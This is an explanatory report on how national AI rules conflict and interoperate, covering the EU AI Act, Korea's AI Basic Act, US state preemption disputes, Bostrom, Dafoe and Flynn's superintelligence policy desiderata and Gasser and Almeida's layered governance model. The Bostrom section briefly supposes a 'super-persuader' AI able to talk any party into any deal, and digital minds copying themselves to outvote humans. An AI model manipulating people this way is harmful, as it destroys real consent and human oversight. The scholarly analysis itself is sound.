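# AI governance that works across countries, and the problem of differing national rules

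## What it means for AI rules to work across borders

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutional practices that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of its binding rules come from national governments or, in Europe, from the European Union (EU). But a company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access to it almost anywhere. Several governments may therefore claim authority over the same software, and each writes its rules for its own reasons. A jurisdiction is a territory with the power to make and enforce its own laws, such as a country, a US state like California, or the EU. AI rules work across borders when the rules of different jurisdictions are compatible enough that a developer can obey them all and each government can still enforce its own.

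### One model, three countries

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company in California trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The company runs the model on rented servers in Ireland, and an employer in Seoul buys access to it to score job applications.

California's claim is based on the place of establishment, since the company has its offices there. Since January 2026, SB 53, the state's law on the most capable models, has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This duty applies even though the customer is Korean.

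South Korea claims authority over AI based on where it is used. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, as Moore notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Act counts hiring among its "high-impact" uses. Because a legal claim on a foreign company does not guarantee an answer from it, the Act's enforcement decree may require the company to appoint a representative in Korea. The US International Trade Administration lists three thresholds, any one of which can trigger this requirement: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or a million average daily users in the country.

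Hosting an AI system in Ireland is, by itself, a weak ground for applying the EU AI Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the Act as applying globally to firms that place AI on the EU market. The Act also covers firms outside the EU when people inside it use a system's output. Servers in Dublin that answer queries from Seoul meet neither test. But the operator of those servers handles applicants' personal data from an EU establishment, so it has the duties that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places on data processors.

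If the Seoul employer instead scores candidates for its Paris office, the output is used in the EU, so the AI Act can apply to both the employer and the Californian developer.

The place of harm matters mostly after something has gone wrong. For damage claims, the general rule in the EU's Rome II Regulation is that courts apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. A court in Paris could therefore apply French law to a loss in France even if the fault arose in California.

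### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

Regulatory fragmentation occurs when jurisdictions set differing or conflicting rules for the same AI systems. When rules differ without conflicting, a firm can obey both at a cost. For example, South Korea and the EU both have transparency rules for AI-generated content, and a developer can build a separate labelling system for each market or a single one that meets the stricter requirement on every point.

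When rules conflict, a company cannot obey them all, however much it spends on compliance. The Irish servers could produce such a case. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can compel a US provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The GDPR does not recognize such an order unless it is based on an international agreement, though there may be other legal grounds for the transfer. Without an agreement or other grounds, a company with applicants' files in Dublin would have to break one of the two laws.

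Firms can also exploit differences between national rules through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or structuring an activity so that it falls under weaker rules. How well this works depends on which of the grounds in the case above a law uses. A company can escape a law that depends on where it is established by moving, but it gains much less by moving if the law depends on where people use the product. The Californian company could shift its servers from Ireland to any other country and the Korean Act would still apply.

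### Ways to make rules fit

Differing rules are interoperable when work done to comply with one counts towards complying with another. The EU added a limited form of this to its own law in July 2026. When AI is a safety component of a machine, the machine has to satisfy the EU's machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) establishes a presumption that a high-risk AI system meeting the technical standards written for the AI Act also meets the corresponding machinery requirements, so the manufacturer does the work only once. The presumption lasts until machinery has AI standards of its own.

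Writers use the term "interoperability" in different ways. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules", meant to ease trade, lower barriers for new firms and prevent "venue shopping" (arbitrage). The paper treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept because both simplify the regulatory landscape. This hides a choice governments face between making their rules the same, which is harmonisation, and keeping different rules but making the differences easier to manage, which is interoperability.

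Governments have five main ways to make rules fit, here from the loosest to the tightest:

- Shared principles commit governments to common aims and leave the rules to each of them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019.
- A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement of one framework to its counterpart in another. Singapore and the United States published one in 2023 for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST.
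- Mutual recognition is an agreement by which jurisdictions accept each other's tests, certificates or approvals while keeping their own rules. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covers telecommunications equipment, among other goods.
- Harmonisation puts a single text in place of many. The EU AI Act does this for 27 member states.
- A common regulator enforces the shared text. The EU's AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over AI systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

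Governments give up more at each step down this list. They give up almost nothing with a crosswalk, while mutual recognition requires them to trust a foreign inspector. Under harmonisation they can no longer write the rule on their own, and under a common regulator they can no longer decide when to enforce it.

Countries can also agree on a text well before they agree on how to enforce it, as the EU has found. National authorities enforce the parts of the AI Act that the AI Office does not, and each member state had to designate its own by 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum found that about a year later only a limited number of states, including Ireland, Italy and Cyprus, had formally notified the Commission of a single point of contact. Worldwide, AI has no common regulator. In interviews for *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026), industry figures in Singapore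 suggested borrowing from aviation, where an international body sits above national regulators who apply globally agreed rules.

### The law in December 2026

Lawyers call binding rules "hard law" and standards, codes and principles "soft law". The table includes both kinds, along with statutes that carry no penalties. The dates for state laws, except SB 53's, come from AI Law Tracker, a compliance site, as of July 2026. Rows marked "late 2025" describe the law at that time.

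| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Does it bind companies? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | Yes, directly in every member state | 1 August 2024; main duties start in stages from 2 February 2025 to 2 August 2028 |
| United States, federal | Executive Order 14365; no general AI statute | No; it instructs federal agencies | Signed 11 December 2025 |
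| United States, states | Separate state statutes | Yes | California SB 53 and Illinois HB 3773: 1 January 2026. California SB 942: 2 August 2026. Colorado SB 26-189 and New York RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 |
| China (late 2025) | Interim Measures on generative AI services; measures on labelling AI content | Yes | 15 August 2023; 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes; regulators generally defer fines during 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
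| Japan (late 2025) | AI Promotion Act | A statute, but without penalties for companies | Fully from 1 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom (late 2025) | White paper with five principles for existing regulators | No; regulators rely on existing law | Published March 2023 |

Accounts of the EU's AI Act from before July 2026 give some dates that no longer hold. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Companies had expected to meet most of its strictest rules, those for "high-risk" systems, from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed those rules, citing the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that were to oversee conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements.

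High-risk systems in listed fields such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. High-risk systems meant for public authorities and already on the market before the new rules start have until 2 August 2030. The Seoul employer with a Paris vacancy therefore has another year before the high-risk rules on hiring tools apply to it.

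The same amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, which was also the deadline for image, audio, video and text generators on the market before August to meet the Act's requirement to mark synthetic content.

South Korea's Act is much narrower. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that it covers three areas: high-impact uses, safety duties for high-performance models, and transparency for generative AI. The responsible ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally hold off on investigations and fines. The law is therefore in force but has had little effect on companies so far.

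China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so their reach depends on where the service is used. Japan's statute mainly sets tasks for the government, and companies are expected to cooperate. The British white paper left AI to existing regulators in data protection, competition, medicines and other fields.

### The American dispute over state laws

The United States faces the same problem among its own states. Congress has passed no general AI statute, the states have written their own laws, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so alone. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*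 makes clear that the White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, cancelled no state law.

The order instead puts pressure on states. It told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. The task force was formed on 9 January 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these events and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

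Colorado's 2024 AI Act became the test case. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disfavour protected groups. The administration argued that the Act conflicted with federal law in the strict sense, because a developer could not obey both. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the administration claimed that a developer would be deceiving the public if a state forced it to alter truthful outputs to make results more even across groups. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement making this argument. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

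No court has decided whether the conflict was real. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the 2024 Act, but Colorado replaced it on 14 May, before any ruling. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The commission's July proposal therefore centred on a rule that Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

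ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, other states were regulating AI more. Illinois legislators passed a safety bill for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

Only Congress can end the argument, and its members disagree about how much state law to displace. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would create new federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in exchange for a three-year limit on state lawmaking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state law so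 broadly.

The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their own purchasing rules and their rules for businesses and people who use AI. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that this override of state law is meant to match the functions the federal law would take over. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. Congress had not passed it by the end of November.

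By then Trahan wanted "floor preemption" instead, which she called for in her summary of 19 November. State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. A federal ceiling would harmonise the rules fully by giving developers one set of duties nationwide, whereas a floor would harmonise only the minimum, and developers could still face stricter demands in some states. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill's authors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer will not be obvious for a law that is stricter than the federal one on audits but looser on incident reports.

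## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn: what governance of superintelligence would need

The laws in force in December 2026 are about AI systems that companies already sell. A decade earlier, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, three researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the more speculative question of what governments and companies should want from AI policy if machines come to far surpass human abilities. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016) lists desiderata, or qualities that a good policy should have, but does not say how to achieve them.

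Bostrom and colleagues' 2016 working paper was version 3.4. The quotations here come from version 4.3, which dates from 2018, has a new title, and became a book chapter, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). The 2018 abstract uses the term "vector field" for the paper's method, but the 2016 abstract does not.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use "superintelligence" to mean general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". They picture cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that may quickly build better versions of themselves. They assume without argument that this will happen this century. Their conclusions depend on that assumption and rest on reasoning about a hypothetical case, with no data on how governments have behaved.

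### The vector field method

Governments disagree about what policy should achieve, and a paper built on one moral theory would persuade only people who already hold it. Bostrom and colleagues take each reader's values as given and ask how superintelligence should change the policies that follow from them.

The method starts from any public policy goal and the weight, X, that someone gives it today. The next step is to list the special circumstances, Y, that superintelligence would bring, such as very fast economic growth. The last step is to look for a function, f_Y, that converts X into f_Y(X), the weight the same person should give the goal under those circumstances.

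In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If one government gives a goal a weight of 2 out of 10, another gives it 7, and the circumstances add 1 to both, the weights become 3 and 8. The governments still disagree as much as before, but each now has a reason to move its policy in the same direction. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map does with wind. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way a position should shift.

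Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use the example of economic equality, which is central to policy in some ideologies and a minor concern in others. Suppose the world economy grew so much that 5% of its output could give everyone alive $40,000 a year. They estimate that output would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, when 5% would have come to only about $530 per person. A government that cares little about equality might refuse to spend 5% of output on so small a benefit, yet agree once the same share would end poverty. The reasoning also applies between countries. If a state is so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give people everywhere a good life, the important thing is that it gives something.

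In this example, f makes the size of X almost irrelevant, as long as X is above zero. A libertarian who puts a little weight on equality and a socialist who puts a great deal on it could support the same guaranteed income. Someone who thinks redistribution is wrong in itself would still oppose it, however cheap it became. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accept this limit, since they apply the argument only to values that meet little objection apart from cost.

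The method fails if superintelligence has an unrelated implication for every ideology. In that case, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", with one entry per ideology, and analysts would have to argue for one set of values after all or work through them one at a time.

Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Even people who share the same politics may therefore want policy on its timing to move in different directions.

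A footnote in the 2018 version shows another limit, probably a more serious one for relations between countries. Superintelligence might give two countries more reason to harm each other. That would be a pattern, but the authors leave it out because nobody would want "attack each other more" as a general policy. This is sensible for a list of common aims, but it also hides the rivalry that makes common rules hard to agree on. Some of the agreement the method finds therefore comes from how the authors set it up. Growth does not help here either, because two states that each want to be the stronger one cannot both succeed.

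### Twelve desiderata in four groups

| Group | What it concerns | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The total gain from AI, and how to avoid losing it | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization; non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Who gets wealth, status and power | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity |
| Population | New beings, especially digital minds | Mind crime prevention; population policy |
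| Process | How institutions make decisions | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

"Epsilon-magnanimity" refers to the point about the 0.1%. Mathematicians use epsilon for a very small positive number, and in a very rich world even a little generosity can do a lot of good. "Mind crime" is the mistreatment of software that can suffer. Population policy matters because digital minds could copy themselves fast enough to outvote everyone else. "Continuity" means avoiding needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not claim that the list is complete, and they do not rank its items.

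### Coordination failure across borders

The paper's strongest argument for governance above the national level is that countries acting separately could produce a catastrophe that none of them wants. This could happen if a technology, such as an engineered pathogen, made mass destruction easy. If any country's laboratories could build it, a ban in most countries would protect nobody, and preventing the catastrophe might take "extreme and novel forms of global agreement, surveillance, restraint, and cooperation".

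Another route is a race to build superintelligence first, which Bostrom had modelled formally with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Developers in a race have reasons to spend less on safety research, to refuse delays for testing, and to avoid any method of control that uses extra computing power or makes the system perform worse.

The third route is a race to the bottom between jurisdictions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a world economy that runs on digital workers, some of which can suffer. A country that forbids mistreating them raises its costs, loses business to countries that allow it, and ends up "competitively disadvantaged and marginalized". Other countries see this and weaken their own protections.

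This argument depends on how the protective law is designed. A country with a large market could apply its rule to everything sold there, wherever the digital workers run, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does for today's systems. But the importing country would have to know how a foreign company treats its digital workers, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that such minds can be "invisible, running deep inside some microprocessor". The rule would therefore be hard to enforce without inspections abroad, which need the other country's cooperation. The paper gives no example of a country that weakened its AI rules under such pressure, so it shows how a race to the bottom could happen but not how likely one is.

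All three routes involve harm or pressure that crosses borders. By contrast, a hiring tool that misjudges applicants in Seoul mainly harms people in Seoul, and South Korea can regulate it alone. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say that superintelligence would raise problems that differ in many ways from those of near-term AI. Their argument does not weaken the case for letting countries set different hiring rules.

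### Conditional stabilization

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that if a coordination failure would lead to catastrophe without drastic measures, someone should take those measures in time. They suggest that three such measures might need to be available: strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge, intensive global surveillance, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. They also consider favouring paths of development that give one actor a large enough lead to stabilise the world by itself.

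Their milder suggestions are closer to ordinary diplomacy. Governments could work harder on existing global problems, partly as practice for larger ones. International forums could rehearse hypothetical emergencies, and scholars could study world government more seriously.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn are not recommending global surveillance now, but they want it to be available if the condition is met. Many people would object even to the option. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. Rost applies this idea to an AI that governs people, but it applies just as well to a government that could shut down every other country's laboratories. Conditional stabilization also needs someone to judge whether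 the condition holds. A false alarm could bring in a world regime unnecessarily, and a late one could be useless, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not say who should decide.

### Risk imposed on people abroad

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn begin their argument about fairness with "a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan" who has never heard of AI. If a company elsewhere builds superintelligence and it goes wrong, she dies with everyone else. She bears part of the risk without having agreed to it, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if it goes well. Their desideratum of universal benefit extends this to everybody alive at the time and to anyone else the transition could harm.

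Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them before any harm occurs, especially where payment afterwards would be impossible. Ordinary liability law provides payment only after the damage, which requires a court, a claimant and a solvent defendant. These might not survive the kind of catastrophe the three have in mind. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create without paying them for the benefits they spread could discourage useful experiments.

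Countries also have a self-interested reason to share the gains from superintelligence. When nobody knows who will build it or where, a promise to share can insure each country against losing. Most people would also prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives. This bargain is easiest to strike while the winner is unknown, because a country that expects to win has less reason to insure against losing. That period may be ending. Writing in 2025, Bostrom took the United States as his main example of a host country because development was concentrated there.

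Even if the girl were paid generously for bearing the risk, she would not have consented to it, because she never had the chance to refuse.

### Speed against consent

Bostrom and colleagues point out that countries usually take years or decades to develop good international norms and institutions. Superintelligence might change the world faster than that. They therefore include speed and decisiveness among their desiderata, meaning a capacity to "decide and impose global governance arrangements" much faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

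The word "impose" is hard to reconcile with what Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say elsewhere about consent. They call consent "a hugely important principle" for relations between states as well as between individuals, and list it with legitimacy, participation and accountability among the things people widely want from government. Negotiation and ratification are slow partly because states use them to give their consent.

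Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also expect AI to make consent less reliable. They imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any person or group into almost any deal. If one side in a treaty negotiation had such a system, the other side's signature would be weak evidence of real consent. They suggest that consent might count only if the weaker party also had a capable AI adviser. Under their desideratum of adaptability, institutions should be able to revise norms of this kind by dropping some, reinterpreting others and defending others more strongly. They do not settle which of these approaches should apply to the consent of states.

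Rules that outsiders impose may also fail in practice. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018) draws on research into how law spreads between countries and concludes that coercion destroys a rule's legitimacy. It describes changes forced on a state as "at best symbolic and short-lived" because people inside the state block their implementation. The time saved by skipping consent could then be lost during implementation. This objection is strong against any arrangement that relies on national officials to carry it out, but weaker against a global surveillance regime with its own means of enforcement, though such a regime would also have the least consent behind it.

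States could try to get both by agreeing in advance on a body that may act quickly in an emergency, within fixed limits. The paper does not develop this idea. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to grow.

The authors suggest in a parenthesis that, instead of speeding up government, the world could have "a capacity to moderate the pace of developments", so that slower decision-making and coordination would still work. This leaves room for ordinary treaties and for consent, and the 2026 proposals to pace AI development rest on a similar idea. However, slowing down also needs coordination. By the paper's reasoning about races, a country that slows down alone loses the lead to countries that do not, unless it is already far ahead.

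Bostrom has since argued that only a limited delay would be worthwhile. In the simplest calculation in his 2026 paper, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Launching at once is then better than never launching if the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. When waiting makes the technology safer, a delay is often best in his models, but typically one of less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. Under many of the assumptions he considers, he favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

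These results leave out future generations, whose existence is a large part of the usual case for caution. They also average over everyone alive, so they don't address what a country may do if its people would rather wait. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Aims without an institution

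The paper does not propose a way to make national rules work together. It does not design an institution, draft a treaty or name a body to monitor developers, pay compensation or order a slowdown. In the abstract of the 2016 version, Bostrom and colleagues say that concrete policy options "will require additional work", and in the later version they leave these options to further research. They think proposals would have to be tailored to particular actors, since governments, companies and foundations have different powers. Dafoe also said in the summary of a 2017 talk that designing and enacting effective global AI policy would take much work.

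The paper provides criteria for judging other people's proposals. A treaty that took fifteen years to ratify, for example, would do badly on speed, and one that shared gains only among its members would do badly on universal benefit. The paper does not evaluate the usual ways to make national rules compatible, such as crosswalks or mutual recognition, and its most specific options, such as a singleton, go well beyond even a common regulator.

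The criteria are loose, however. Rost objects that the paper "does not specify necessary conditions or construct a failure taxonomy". A world surveillance regime might do very well on stabilization and very badly on adaptability, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give no rule for deciding whether it passes. Rost's own framework is clearer, because a proposal that fails any one of its six conditions is inadequate. But Rost concedes that existing institutions such as central banks do not meet all six perfectly, so a test this strict could reject every option available in an emergency.

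Subsidiarity, one of Rost's conditions, has no counterpart among the paper's twelve desiderata. It is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them effectively. It supports global action on risks that no country can handle alone, and it protects national rules on everything else. Under this principle, self-government is valuable even when a higher authority would be more efficient. Without subsidiarity, the paper's list contains many reasons to move power to a higher level and few to keep it where it is.

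Erdélyi and Goldsmith start from conflicts between national rules and propose a new intergovernmental organisation for AI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, review seven models for such bodies, including one for "stabilization and emergency response".

### Bostrom's later proposal

Nine years after the first version of his paper with Dafoe and Flynn, Bostrom (2025) considers a concrete model for governing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. In this model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and investors from all over the world, including rival governments, could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

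Under the model, other countries could exert influence by voting their shares, regulating AI products on their own territory and, as a last resort, seizing data centres there. Bostrom also describes a technical veto in which a group of countries hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres keep running only while enough of those countries send regular approval. He hopes that states might agree on an international framework with basic safeguards, within which each country would write its own more specific regulations, but he leaves the details aside. He argues that new international bodies could take "many years or decades" to establish, while companies and property law already exist. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom says that he offers the model for comparison with others and without a high level of conviction.

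Shareholding is a weak substitute for universal benefit. Bostrom compares his shareholding model with an AGI project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans shared in it equally, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. His model is therefore only slightly less unequal on this measure, and a girl in an Azerbaijani village probably owns no shares. Bostrom replies that governments would tax part of the profits, and that states and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, though nothing in the model obliges them to.

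## Gasser and Almeida: governance in three layers

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) appeared a year after the first version of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper and covers the AI that companies were already selling. Urs Gasser is a legal scholar who then directed Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and Virgilio Almeida is a Brazilian computer scientist. They set aside "strong" AI, which could apply intelligence to any problem, because experts disputed whether it was possible, while narrower systems in courts, hospitals and cars already needed governing. Their five-page article proposes what they call a heuristic for sorting rules and institutions, and reports no data.

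### Three problems and what they require

Gasser and Almeida begin with information asymmetry. Developers know far more about their systems than users or regulators do, and only a few experts understand the underlying techniques. Governance therefore needs ways to help everyone better understand what AI systems do.

Another problem is the lack of normative consensus, or agreement on what is desirable. AI brings benefits as well as risks, and its designers often have to trade one against the other. Governance needs settings in which governments, companies and the public can weigh the risks against the benefits and look for agreement. Values also vary between countries, so the resulting frameworks have to be able to work together.

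Even if everyone understood AI and agreed on what they wanted from it, governments might still lack suitable tools, a problem Gasser and Almeida call a mismatch. Under command-and-control regulation, a state sets a rule and punishes those who break it. This is hard to do well when the technology is complex and its effects are uncertain. Gasser and Almeida conclude that governance should combine several kinds of instruments and share responsibility among many actors.

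Gasser and Almeida give the mismatch the least support of the three, with no example of a law that failed because of it. Later evidence is mixed. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is the kind of trouble they had in mind, but its outright bans, which are command-and-control rules, took effect on schedule.

### Modularity and layers

Gasser and Almeida looked to the Internet for a better way to design AI governance. Engineers manage complex systems through modularity. They group tasks that depend heavily on each other and keep the links between groups few and simple. Layering is a form of modularity that stacks the groups so that each uses the services of the one below.

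Their main example is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, which the International Organization for Standardization developed in the late 1970s. It divides communication between computers into seven layers, with physical signals at the bottom and applications such as email at the top. Neighbouring layers exchange data through a fixed interface, an agreed form for passing data between them. An email program therefore works the same way whether its messages travel by cable or radio, and nobody has to rewrite it when a phone switches from Wi-Fi to a mobile network.

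The legal scholar Christopher Yoo, whom Gasser and Almeida cite, writes in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013) that engineers working on one layer can ignore most of what happens inside the others, which reduces the effort of coordination and lets teams test and innovate in parallel. Layering is attractive for governance across borders because countries could agree about one layer while still disagreeing about another.

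Gasser and Almeida also cite a looser model by David Clark, one of the Internet's chief architects. *Characterizing Cyberspace* (Clark, 2010) describes four layers. The bottom layer is physical devices, which have a location and so fall under some country's jurisdiction. The second is the logical building blocks, such as protocols and software platforms. The third is the information that people store and send, and the top layer is the people themselves. Clark explains that in strict layering the upper layers depend on the lower ones, "as a house sits on its foundation", but do not influence them. He calls the relationship in his own model "much less precise", because people both use and create information.

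### The technical, ethical and legal layers

In Gasser and Almeida's model, three layers of governance sit between society and AI applications.

The technical layer consists of algorithms and data. Its instruments are standards, rules for collecting and managing data, and principles for accountable algorithms. Gasser and Almeida take five principles from a 2016 seminar of computer scientists at Dagstuhl in Germany: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. The seminar also suggested that developers publish a social impact statement.

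The ethical layer consists of broad principles that apply to every kind of AI. These can come from human rights or from professional bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE. Gasser and Almeida say, for example, that an insurer violates the principle of equal or fair treatment if its AI charges a group higher premiums because of variables such as gender or age. European law applies this principle differently to sex and age. The EU's highest court ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer set individual premiums by sex, but German law still lets them use age if they can justify it by accepted methods of calculating risk.

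The social and legal layer creates institutions and gives them responsibilities. Gasser and Almeida borrow an example from the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who proposed a public body with the power to define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability (liability without fault). Lawmakers could start from existing law and the principles from the other two layers.

Gasser and Almeida wrote that standards and principles for algorithms could come in the near term, and that states could pass specific laws in the medium and long term, once applications had matured. The principles did come early. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, a chapter completed in March 2024, Gasser counts several hundred sets of AI ethics principles, followed by hundreds of legislative and regulatory initiatives. But in the EU, the AI Act came before its technical standards, the reverse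 of the order Gasser and Almeida expected.

### Borders and interoperability

Gasser and Almeida address differences between countries in two short statements. They write that a global system must be flexible enough to accommodate cultural differences and "bridge gaps across different national legal systems", and that a future model must "provide for interoperability among different frameworks and approaches".

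For the second statement they cite *Interop* (2012), which Gasser wrote with the legal scholar John Palfrey. Palfrey and Gasser divide interoperability into four layers: technology, data, people and institutions. Law belongs to the institutional layer. Companies in two countries need a shared understanding of contract law to work together, but the countries do not need identical legal systems, and it is hard to identify the few things that have to match. Palfrey and Gasser compare this to the American railways of the nineteenth century. Companies could run different trains, hire staff in their own way and choose what to carry, as long as they agreed on track gauge and a few other specifications.

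The year before the book, Gasser and Palfrey (2011) defined legal interoperability in *Fostering innovation and trade in the global information society* as "the working-together among legal norms", within one country or between several. They treat it as a matter of degree. Laws can range from roughly similar to identical, and even identical laws work together less well if courts enforce them differently. Their example is two international copyright treaties from the 1990s, which national legislators implemented and courts then interpreted in different ways.

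Gasser and Palfrey think lawmakers should aim for legal interoperability by default, because it lowers the cost of doing business across borders and encourages innovation. They admit that the evidence on innovation is largely anecdotal. They also warn of "lock-in", in which countries that have aligned their laws find it hard to replace a poor rule with a better one. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, took a similar view in *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016*. Its chapter on interoperability recommends an optimal level of legal interoperability rather than the maximum, and rejects a uniform "world law" because jurisdictions learn from each other's experiments.

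*A Layered Model for AI Governance* ends by proposing a global oversight body. There was no international legal framework for AI at the time, so Gasser and Almeida suggest that this body "could be the curator of global principles and emerging norms". It could be a multistakeholder committee, on which companies, researchers and civil society groups sit alongside governments. A curator would presumably collect norms, compare them and keep them up to date, which is much less than a single international regulator would do. Gasser and Almeida give the proposal only one sentence, and do not say who would choose the members or what the committee should do when two governments' norms contradict each other.

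The Internet has bodies of this kind, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of its protocols. Computer makers have a strong reason to follow the basic protocols, because a computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with other computers. But an AI system can ignore an ethical principle and still work just as well, so an AI committee would need governments or large customers to make developers follow its principles.

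### A credit score in Germany and Brazil

Suppose a company sells the same credit-scoring system to banks in Germany and Brazil. The system estimates how likely each applicant is to repay a loan.

At the technical layer, the company could use much of the same work in every country. It could use one format to document its training data, one method to test accuracy and one kind of log to let auditors reconstruct a score. But a model that predicts defaults well among German borrowers might do badly among Brazilians, whose incomes and credit histories follow different patterns, so the company would still have to repeat the accuracy test on Brazilian data.

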